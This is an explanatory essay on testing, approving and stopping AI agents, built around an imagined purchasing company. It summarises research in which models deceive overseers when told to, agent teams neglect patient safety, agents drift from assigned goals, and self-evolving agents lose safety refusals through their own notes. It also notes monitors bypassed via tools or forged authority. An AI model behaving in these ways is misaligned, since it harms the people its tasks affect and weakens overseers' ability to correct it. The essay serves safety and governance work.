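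These figures don't mean that nine out of ten real attempts at oversight would fail, because Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a human programmer. They also calculated the multi-step results from single-step games, assuming that failures at different steps are independent. The more useful finding is that the result depends heavily on the task. They recommend designing tasks in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from added skill than its opponent does. Checking a payee against a fixed list is such a task, because a cleverer agent gains almost nothing, whereas judging whether an email is honest may well favour the cleverer side.

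Newer work hasn't settled whether automated reviewers can fill this role. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a method that has formal guarantees and works while an agent is in use, whereas much earlier research was about training. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no research on how people could oversee very large volumes of AI output.

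### Why teams of agents need a safety lead

Companies also ask agents to check each other's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents behaves as safely as one agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both with these patients, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

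The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's catch rate was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On another task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a company can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

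Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but among runs that were alike in these three behaviours, the difference was about 4 points. This is good evidence for the explanation but not proof, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them at random. The evidence was weaker in the news task.

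Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety wasn't enough either. Naming one of the eight coding agents as safety lead worked better, raising the sepsis score by 26 points on average. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. A reviewer could only approve one agent's part or send it back, and each part can look fine even when the whole program misses patients.

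The lead alone had uneven results across models and tasks. Combining it with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable arrangement and raised the sepsis score by 32 points. The specification seems to have worked differently from the lead. It probably made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work, since it didn't make them test more or find more problems. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

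Suppose the purchasing company uses one agent to read invoices, another to maintain the supplier file and a third to make payments. Each could approve the others' work and still let a false invoice through, because every step looks fine on its own. The company could make one agent responsible for checking that the real supplier gets the money, and let it halt the others. That agent would still need a person to oversee it, since it could make the same mistake as the others.

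### Whose authority does the reviewer extend?

Supporters of automated review argue that it lets people govern more agent activity than they could read themselves. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), Emre Kazim proposes that one AI system should monitor another under rules that people set, with records they can inspect. People would stop reviewing individual outputs and take responsibility for the rules, the limits and the results. Kazim runs Holistic AI, an AI governance company, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But his proposal fits Beer's idea of amplification. Yang and colleagues' results also support it, because one sentence about whose files an agent may delete improved decisions on many actions that no person would have had time to read.

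The opposing view is that automated review moves authority to whoever writes and tests the reviewer. Anthropic writes the classifier's fixed instructions and default rules, and can change them. In March, the defaults blocked agents from sending code straight to a project's main branch, but by October they allowed it. A company that relied on the old rule could have lost that protection without choosing to. Authority can also move within the company. According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer's personal exception can override the organisation's soft rules, but not its hard rules or a separate list of banned commands that Claude Code checks before it consults the classifier.

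Both sides seem partly right. Automated review extends the authority of people who can say in advance what they want, but those people may work for the software supplier. The purchasing company can keep more of that authority by writing its own limits, putting its firmest prohibitions outside the classifier, and reading changes to the default rules as carefully as it would changes to a contract.

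The company should also run its own tests, which is much easier with an automated reviewer than with a buyer. Again, a reviewer must catch about 300 bad payments without a miss to show that it misses less than about 1 percent. Testing a buyer with two planted invoices a day would take 150 working days, while the software could probably finish in an afternoon. But somebody has to invent the 300 payments, and the result covers only the kinds of fraud that person thought to include. If the software's supplier chooses the cases, the test is limited to that supplier's idea of a bad payment. The buyer, who has dealt with the companies sending the invoices for ten years, should help write the test.

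## Does approval still hold after the system changes or enters a new environment?

A company that tests and approves an agent has evidence about one version of that agent under one set of conditions. Zhu and Cai distinguish four parts of the system: the model, harness, environment and delegator. If any of these changes, the company has a different system, and somebody has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

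Most of an approval often still holds after a system changes or enters a new environment. A purchasing agent that read invoices correctly last week will probably still do so after a minor update. But an approval looks the same on paper even when the evidence behind it is out of date. One cause is drift, a gradual change in a system's behaviour or surroundings that makes earlier tests and approvals less informative.

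### How approvals lapse

A software supplier can train the model further, or replace it, without the customer doing anything. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, imagines a hiring tool whose vendor swaps in a newer underlying model, significantly changing the tool's accuracy. In another version, the HR department lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings. This may change the risks to applicants even though nobody has touched the code or the training data.

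New tools and stored memory change the harness. If the purchasing agent gains the ability to open supplier accounts, its old record is no evidence of how it will use that ability, because it never had it before. Memory is harder to handle because it grows every day. If every change to the harness ended approval, an agent with a memory would lose its approval within a day.

The users can also change. The buyers who tested the agent may have learned to give it exact instructions, while colleagues who join later may just write "order the usual".

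A new environment often changes several of these things at once. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude agent ran a small office shop. The agent lost money at first, then did much better in Anthropic's offices after the company gave it improved models and a second agent as its "CEO". When the same system moved to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its success at Anthropic was poor evidence of how it would perform at the Journal, where the customers were different.

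An approval can even lapse because another system changes. CERRE imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One rates each patient's surgical risk, and others use that rating to suggest anaesthetic doses and to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor then improves its accuracy for elderly patients. "High risk" now refers to a somewhat different group of people, so the other systems may receive inputs outside the range their vendors tested. The ward alarm could get worse even though nobody has changed it.

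### The same action in two settings

Suppose the purchasing agent has permission to publish its changes to the ordering scripts. Publishing to a private repository lets colleagues read the changes. Running the same command on a public repository lets anyone read them, along with any supplier prices or bank passwords in the files, even though the agent's skill hasn't changed.

The setting can also change without any action by the agent. For example, a colleague who makes a private repository public usually publishes its whole history, including any passwords that somebody deleted from the current version months ago.

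The company should approve an action together with its destination, as in "publish to these two repositories while they are private", and have a program check each time that the repository is one of the two and is still private. Payment caps should likewise specify a currency, because a cap of 5,000 is worth roughly €13 in Hungarian forints and €14,000 in Kuwaiti dinars.

### Skills that carry over without the goal

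A system can keep all its skills in a new setting but use them to pursue an unintended goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

The early demonstrations used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it tended to miss the coin and run to the end. Getting the coin and running to the end had earned the same reward during training, so no test on those levels could have shown which goal the agent had learned.

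*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the result and found that more varied training helped. When the researchers placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to collect it anywhere. The training levels had to distinguish collecting the coin from reaching the end of the level, but they didn't have to include every possible coin position.

If the cheapest suppliers in the purchasing company's old market were also reliable, its tests there would not have shown whether the agent looks for good value or simply buys from the cheapest supplier. The company needs test cases where the cheapest supplier is a bad choice, ideally before it enters a market where such cases are common.

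### Agents that move away from their instructions

An agent built on a language model receives its goal in writing but may still move away from it during a long task, which researchers call goal drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured this over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, or very roughly 75,000 words. All the agents it evaluated tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period and faced pressure to pursue a different goal.

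*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the same kind of simulation, where an agent manages a stock portfolio. The agent was told to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed it to reduce emissions. The two goals required different stocks, so drift was roughly the share of money in stocks that didn't suit the assigned goal. Over 30 rounds, the newer models hardly drifted, unlike the older GPT-4o-mini.

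The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue it for ten rounds. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the pressure when they started from scratch, but generally drifted further when they continued this run. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

Suppose a company replaces the model behind its purchasing agent but keeps the old logs and memory. The new model may pass every test with an empty memory, then start copying the old model's behavior on its first day of real work. The company should therefore test the new model with the logs and memory it will inherit.

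Another of their experiments resembles the move to a new market. The agent pursued profit for 15 rounds, and then the researchers rewrote its instructions to make lower emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it acts did much better. Rewriting an agent's instructions for a new country may have less effect than the company expects if the agent's context still contains a long history of the old work.

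Each trading test used only about ten runs per model, and AI companies have since released much stronger models. A second simulation, set in an emergency room, suggested that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the environment. So the experiments are more useful for deciding what a company should test than for estimating how often a current agent will drift.

### Agents that change themselves

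Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harm from agents that update their own models, memories, tools or workflows. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and wrote notes on strategies for later use. The agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before this work and 54.4 percent afterward, when it could see its notes. Telling it to treat the notes as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9 percent.

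The notes in the agent's memory came from normal programming work, so a filter for harmful material might have found nothing. A workflow change was similarly hard to judge by reading it. An automated search for better ways to write code produced a workflow in which the model writes three answers and then combines them. Refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent after this seemingly harmless change, partly because the combining step favoured more detailed answers, including harmful ones.

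Some changes were gradual and others sudden. When models trained on data they had generated, their safety scores declined over 200 training steps. A simulated customer-service agent with a memory behaved steadily until a sudden collapse at round 60. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Each check used only ten test questions, so the exact timing matters less than the cause. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for this problem, puts more weight on many similar memories building up under biased feedback. It also covers attackers who disguise harmful experiences as success stories so the agent keeps them.

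A quarterly audit suits gradual change better than sudden change. If a sudden change comes at a random moment in the quarter, the audit will find it about 32 working days later on average. By then the purchasing agents, at 2,000 actions a day, would have taken around 65,000. Short nightly automated tests would cost little and reduce that to one day's actions, at least for the faults the tests cover.

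Shao and colleagues also give an example that combines self-modification with a new setting. An agent writes a tool that removes names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records, then reuses it on medical records. The tool works as before, but it leaves in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify patients.

### What regulators do about change

Regulators of medical devices, cars and aircraft faced this problem before most companies had AI agents. Their rules differ mainly in what an approval is tied to.

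| Field | What the approval is tied to | What needs no new approval |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | The device and a plan for changing it | Planned changes, made and tested as planned |
| Automated vehicles | The vehicle and stated driving conditions | Driving anywhere within those conditions |
| High-risk AI, EU | The provider's first assessment | Continued learning that the provider planned and assessed in advance |
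| Aviation, EU proposal | A version that has finished learning | Nothing learned in operation, which the proposal excludes |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers seek approval for some changes before making them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says the manufacturer's plan should have three parts, and the 2025 version keeps them. The first lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second explains how it will develop and test each change, including the results that count as a pass. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. Once FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

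FDA illustrates the limits with imaginary software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. If the plan covers new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, the manufacturer may add two such phones as long as the software performs as well on them as before. The manufacturer would need a new application to use a heat-sensing camera. It would also need one to offer a version for patients, even if the analysis stayed the same. Most patients can't question a wrong answer as a doctor can, so giving them the software creates risks that the plan doesn't address.

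Approval covers the method for testing a change as well as the change itself. In another FDA example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different standard for determining the correct answers. The manufacturer needs a new application because FDA has not reviewed a test that uses that standard.

The FDA also recommends that manufacturers keep test data separate from training data and compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If a change ultimately fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. The guidance allows software to update itself automatically but suggests limits on those updates.

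An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. For example, Germany's vehicle authority first approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. Outside the domain, the vehicle has to hand over to a driver or bring itself to a safe stop.

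The machine can check whether it is within this operating envelope because it can measure its speed and location. But a list of conditions can leave out combinations of them. Before the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars had experience with both the city's streets and dark traffic lights, but not with thousands of dark lights at once. A domain also describes the car's surroundings, not its software, so an update needs its own tests even if the car never leaves the approved streets.

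According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the EU's AI Act treats a high-risk system in an area such as hiring as a new system that needs a new assessment if its intended purpose changes or if a change may affect whether it complies with the Act. If the system keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and assessed the first time don't count as a "substantial modification".

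This resembles the FDA approach, but the check is often weaker. FDA itself reviews the plan and asks that it cover a small number of specific changes. Under the Act, providers of many high-risk systems, including hiring tools, do the assessment themselves. CERRE points out that the provider also chooses how broad to make it. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but leaves more room for later changes. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes require a new assessment. CERRE thinks the rule suits general-purpose systems poorly because they have no first assessment to compare with.

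The line is harder to draw for AI agents, since nobody lists in advance everything an agent might remember. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways can't currently meet the Act's requirements. That seems right, because a provider that can't tell what changed can't show that it planned the change. The purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk unless it does something like judging people's creditworthiness, but its owner can still apply the same principle.

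The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own regulators, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps that arrangement. The aviation regulator EASA has proposed its own detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and systems built with machine learning, but exclude any that keep learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

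Aviation has the strictest position of the four, but it still allows systems to improve. A manufacturer can collect data from flights, retrain the system on the ground and seek approval for the new version. This takes time, which aircraft makers can accept more easily than a buyer whose supplier has just gone bankrupt.

### A re-approval rule for the new market

The purchasing company can combine a change plan for the agent with a stated domain for the agent's work. It should define the domain by things its payment service can check, such as the supplier's country, the currency, and whether the supplier is already on file.

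Some events should trigger an immediate review: a new model, a new tool or credential, a new group of users, or a request outside the domain. A shift in behaviour should too. If the company approved an agent that marked 5 percent of orders as urgent and it now marks 10 percent, somebody should find out why, even if no single order looks wrong. The approval should also expire after a fixed time, perhaps six months, in case something changes without triggering a review.

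When the agent enters a new country, it leaves its domain. As a starting point, all prohibitions still apply there, but permissions apply only where a mistake would be easy to undo.

| Permission in the old market | At first in the new market |
|---|---|
| Read purchasing email | Carries over, with a separate memory for the new market |
| Draft orders and messages | Carries over |
| Send orders and messages | A local buyer approves each one |
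| Edit the ordering scripts | Only in a separate copy, so that a mistake can't affect the old market |
| Edit the supplier file | Withdrawn |
| Pay suppliers | Withdrawn |

The company should test its own controls before it tests the agent, because a good result from the agent is less reassuring if nobody could have stopped the agent when it went wrong. For example, the company should check whether the payment cap converts currencies and whether the phone check works if nobody in the office speaks the supplier's language.

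The agent can then work through, say, 300 past purchases from the new market, with no access to real money. A buyer who knows the country should choose the purchases and add some examples of local fraud. The set should include cheap suppliers that never deliver, so that the tests can distinguish buying well from just saving money. The company should run the tests twice, once with the agent's memory empty and once with the memory it will bring from the old market. If the results are worse with the old memory, the company can deploy the agent without it.

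After that, the agent starts real work with a buyer approving every order and making the payments. If there are 15 purchases a day, the company will have 300 results to check after 20 working days, including whether the goods arrived and the real supplier got the money. If there were no serious errors, the agent could start paying confirmed suppliers up to €500 at a time. The company could double the limit after every further 300 clean purchases, reaching €8,000 in another 80 working days. After any serious error, it could move the limit back a step. The buyer should keep checking some of the largest payments. The agent should probably get the power to edit the supplier file last, and never together with an unrestricted power to pay.

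These numbers are illustrative. A company that buys printer paper could move faster, and one that buys aircraft parts should move more slowly. But either company should choose its numbers before the trial starts, when nobody is yet impatient for the agent to work at full speed.

### Does re-approval defeat the purpose?

A company may reasonably object that restarting approval after every change removes the benefit of buying an adaptive agent. In the example, the agent needs 20 working days to collect its first 300 results, so if its vendor updates the model every two weeks, the agent will never make a payment. Freezing the agent isn't safe, because a version that can't learn that a supplier has started sending faulty parts will keep ordering them.

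Most changes don't require repeating the whole trial, though the objection would hold if they did. A type of update the company planned for can go through the automated tests in an afternoon, and the agent can keep its existing permissions if the update passes. A person needs to decide only when a change is unplanned or fails the tests. The agent can also learn in a separate copy, which the company tests and releases once a week.

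The agent should be free to record urgent facts immediately, such as a supplier's late delivery, but a new habit, such as skipping a check on rush orders, should wait for the weekly test. The distinction isn't always clear, because an agent may well treat a fact like "The buyer approved the last ten rush orders" as permission.

The quick tests can still miss small changes that add up. Suppose the approved agent gets 1 percent of purchases wrong, and each update adds a tenth of a percentage point. In a test of 300 purchases, the first update raises the expected number of errors from 3 to 3.3, which nobody would notice. After 20 updates, the agent gets 3 percent wrong, or about 9 of the 300. If the company compares each version only with the one before, the twentieth update looks as harmless as the first. Comparing it with the approved version makes the difference clear, since an agent with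 a 1 percent error rate would make nine or more errors in fewer than one test in 200. FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original as well as the one just before it, which addresses this problem.

The comparison has to use the same 300 purchases each time, or an easier set could hide the decline. The company also has to keep those cases out of the agent's memory so that it can't recall the answers. But a fixed set gradually stops resembling the market as new suppliers appear and fraudsters change their methods. So the company also needs a second, smaller set of recent invoices, replaced every month, and should run both the current agent and the originally approved version on it. If both do badly, the market has probably changed, but if only the current version does, the updates are more likely to be at fault.

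## Can people stop the system in time and undo the harm?

Even a carefully tested agent will sometimes go wrong in use, and then somebody has to stop it. That person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do, and do it, so the total time is

$$T = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

If the agent does harm at a steady rate $r$ and stops after time $T$, the total damage is $r \times T$. Suppose the purchasing agent starts making 50 wrong payments a minute. The buyer on call sees an alert after 2 minutes, spends 3 minutes working out what is happening, takes half a minute to decide what to do, and takes another half a minute to freeze the account. After those 6 minutes, there are 300 payments to reverse. At €500 each, they total €150,000, and at ten minutes of phone calls per payment, reversing them takes the buyer and her colleagues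 50 hours of work.

Speed matters even more when harm compounds. If the damage doubles every minute, it grows 64-fold in six minutes but only 8-fold in three.

The buyer can save the most time by freezing the account before she understands the problem. Investigating first takes 3 minutes, which costs €75,000 if the alert is real. If a short freeze costs €300 in late fees and delayed orders, freezing at once is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real is above 0.4 percent. The company should tell her this in advance, because a buyer who expects blame for a needless freeze will probably investigate first.

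### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty program that its staff took 45 minutes to stop. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg.

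When the market opened, the eighth server began filling customers' orders and kept trading after they were filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares.

Staff could have noticed the problem in the 90 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as trading began, so most of the 45 minutes was spent on the steps after noticing the problem. The positions were in an account that collected trades from several sources, which made their origin hard to find. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, and it lagged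 when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second.

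Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. Knight fixed that desk's system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement over the 2012 failure, in its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

### Limits, kill functions and pauses

That rule requires brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches an exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks wrong. Software compares each order with set limits, so nobody has to work out why an order is wrong. Exchanges have similar checks. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) describes "fat-finger limits", which reject very large orders, and price collars, which reject orders at extreme prices. These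 checks let other trading continue.

A limit has to cover money already committed as well as money spent. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these did not include outstanding orders. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes two agents that share a $100,000 budget and exceed it by spending at the same moment, although each acts within its rules. The purchasing company can avoid this by having one program keep the total and reserve the money for each payment before approving it.

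A kill function cancels a firm's unfilled orders and blocks new ones. A person can trigger it, or software can trigger it automatically when losses reach a set level. Knight had an automatic shutdown of this kind for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the router. A kill function can't undo completed trades, so even a shutdown after five minutes would have left Knight with a large unwanted position.

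Exchanges can also pause the whole market. Before 3:25 p.m., US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. If it reaches 20 percent, trading stops for the day. A computer checks the index every second.

The 7 percent pause took effect four times in March 2020, and the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) shows how much time even a simple human step can add. The stock exchanges acted on automatic messages, but staff at the Chicago futures exchange CME halted its related contracts by hand. Although they were already on a conference call waiting to hear that the market had halted, they took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the gaps. They had nothing to diagnose and almost nothing to decide, so a buyer who has to diagnose a problem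 and decide what to do is unlikely to be faster.

### When do pauses help?

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US market fell about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes. CME's software paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, and prices then stabilised and began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) says the pause gave traders time to enter and change orders. CME has an interest in crediting its own software, but the timing fits its explanation.

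The MWCB Working Group, with representatives from exchanges, a regulator and trading firms, concluded that the March 2020 halts appeared to calm the market without harming it. This is hard to prove, since price swings often ease after an extreme and nobody can rerun those days without the halts. Guillaumie and colleagues studied a much larger sample of halts, covering 10,000 financial instruments in the EU during nine months of 2016. Prices swung significantly less after a halt, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which makes trading more expensive. Trading in the halted instrument also mostly stopped on exchanges that had stayed open.

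A trading pause can do harm if people rush to trade before it starts. Economists call this rush the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) predict the effect with a mathematical model and report that market data support the prediction. But Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found that trading slowed near the threshold that triggers a pause. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, on the website of the exchanges' trade association, reports that traders also held back before the March 2020 halts.

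The gap between thresholds may explain part of the disagreement. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause at a 5 percent fall and a halt for the rest of the day at 7 percent, and the first pause came on the first day of trading. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility. In October 1997, US trading paused after a fall of about 4.5 percent. It resumed for 24 minutes, then stopped for the rest of the day when the fall reached about 7 percent. The industry later thought the closeness of the two thresholds might have added to the selling. In March 2020, the second US threshold was much further from the first, and the index never reached it, although it fell further after all four halts.

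A pause seems most likely to backfire when people fear that a longer one will follow soon. This pattern appears in only a few events, and markets differ in other ways. But the purchasing company could have the same problem. If its buyers know that payments freeze for the day once they reach €100,000, they may push their orders through early. A short freeze with a stated end and a separate route for urgent payments would give them less reason to rush.

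### Switching to a fallback in time

In May 2016, a student pilot fainted while turning an F-16 sharply over Arizona. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and called three times for the student to recover, but the student couldn't hear him. At about the time of the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the jet out of the dive.

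Engineers call this run-time assurance. A complex controller, either a person or a program, operates the system. A simpler monitor watches for danger and hands control to a fallback when necessary. The version that switches between two complete controllers is called the Simplex architecture.

Engineers can verify the monitor and the fallback without understanding everything the complex controller might do, and they don't have to repeat that work each time somebody changes the controller. This is a large advantage for an adaptive system, because this part of the safety case would still hold even if the model were replaced every two weeks. But *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and fallback run correctly.

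The switch also has to come while recovery is still possible. Consider a car heading for a wall at speed $v$. If it brakes with deceleration $a$ after a delay $\tau$, it can stop only if its distance from the wall satisfies

$$d \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If a car is 50 metres from a wall, takes half a second to start braking, and slows at 8 metres per second squared, it can stop in time from speeds up to about 88 km/h. At 100 km/h, it will hit the wall even if it starts to brake now. A monitor that waits for the car to break the rule "don't touch the wall" therefore acts too late to prevent the crash.

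*Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the states from which the fallback can always keep the system safe, and the system switches to the fallback at the edge of that region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes switching slightly earlier, to allow for how far the system could move between checks. If the system switches too early, though, the fallback will keep interrupting safe work, and people may be tempted to turn it off.

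The same condition applies to money. Suppose the company must keep €200,000 in its account for Friday's wages. The faulty agent spends €25,000 a minute, and the buyer needs 6 minutes to stop it, so she has to begin stopping it by the time the balance falls to €350,000. A payment service that checks the balance before every payment can let the agent keep spending until the balance is almost €200,000.

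### Why email and the web are harder

An aircraft's monitor can measure height and speed and use physics to predict what will happen next, but no equation predicts how a supplier will react to a careless sentence. A single email can also cause the company permanent harm without any gradual approach to danger that a monitor could detect.

A monitor can partly make up for this by checking each action before it happens. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that tries each action on a copy of the system's model of the world and allows it only if the result obeys the rules. Like Gu and Zhu's gate, it works only if no action can bypass it. In one experiment, three tools produced a restricted effect without going through the relevant check. In another, a forged authority satisfied a requirement that was supposed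 to bind the agent.

Choosing a fallback is also harder, because stopping isn't always safe. A car can often pull over, though Waymo's stalled taxis blocked emergency crews in San Francisco. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback may be to circle safely. If the purchasing agent stops after cancelling one steel order and before placing its replacement, the factory may run out of steel.

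A better fallback for the agent would be to finish its current order, start nothing new, and give a buyer a list of unfinished work. The company should use a simple program for this, not the same model with a different prompt, because the model may have caused the problem. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such methods to language-model agents as an open question. They seem most promising for payments, where a program can check a balance and refuse a transfer, and least promising for predicting the consequences of an email.

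### What can people undo?

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into three kinds: those people can reverse exactly, those they can only compensate for, and those where they can do neither at a reasonable cost. The purchasing agent takes all three kinds of action.

| Action | What the company can do if it was a mistake |
|---|---|
| Edit a script that hasn't run yet | Restore the earlier version |
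| Order too much steel | Cancel, perhaps for a fee, or resell the steel |
| Pay an honest supplier twice | Ask for a refund or a credit on the next invoice |
| Pay a fraudster | Ask the bank to recall the money, often without success |
| Reveal a competitor's price | Apologise |

An agent uses the same command to pay a supplier or a fraudster, so a company can't tell from the command alone whether it could reverse the payment. The company also has to consider who receives the money and how well it knows them.

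In the 1980s, database researchers developed the "saga", a method for jobs too long to reverse all at once. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga divides the job into small steps and gives each one a compensating step. If the agent orders steel and pays a deposit but then can't book a delivery, the program asks for the deposit back and cancels the order. The supplier may refuse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends classifying actions in advance and requiring explicit permission for those that nobody can compensate for.

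Restoring the agent from a backup can make things worse. If the company restores its noon backup at five o'clock, the agent has no memory of the afternoon's payments and may make them again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls such repeated actions a serious recovery failure. Giving every payment a unique number lets the payment service reject the second attempt. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey describe any way to roll back what an agent has done.

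Rollback can also lead people to think everything has been undone, even though it doesn't retract messages or payments. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an undo screen that marks which effects can't be reversed, so that a buyer who clicks "undo" doesn't assume the money has been returned.

Exchanges have more power to undo mistakes than most companies do. They cancelled nearly 21,000 trades after the flash crash, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. They could do this because both sides of each trade had accepted their rules. The purchasing company has no such authority over a supplier's bank.

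### Delaying or holding a single step

The company can delay an irreversible action to leave time to cancel it. If every payment waits in a queue for 10 minutes and the buyer needs 6 minutes to respond, all 300 wrong payments will still be in the queue when she freezes it. *Cordon* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents generally. It lets software roll back local changes, but holds messages and other outside effects until it has checked them.

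The delay has to be longer than the full time people take to respond, counted from the first wrong payment. A ten-minute delay doesn't help if nobody is watching overnight, so payments made at night could wait until the buyers arrive. Most suppliers won't notice such a delay, but it could cause the company to lose an auction.

When only one step looks risky, the company can hold that step and let the agent continue with the rest. *Soteria* (2026) blocks an action that would break a rule and shows the agent a flowchart of its remaining work. If one invoice has unfamiliar bank details, the agent can still order printer paper and pay other suppliers while a buyer calls to check the details.

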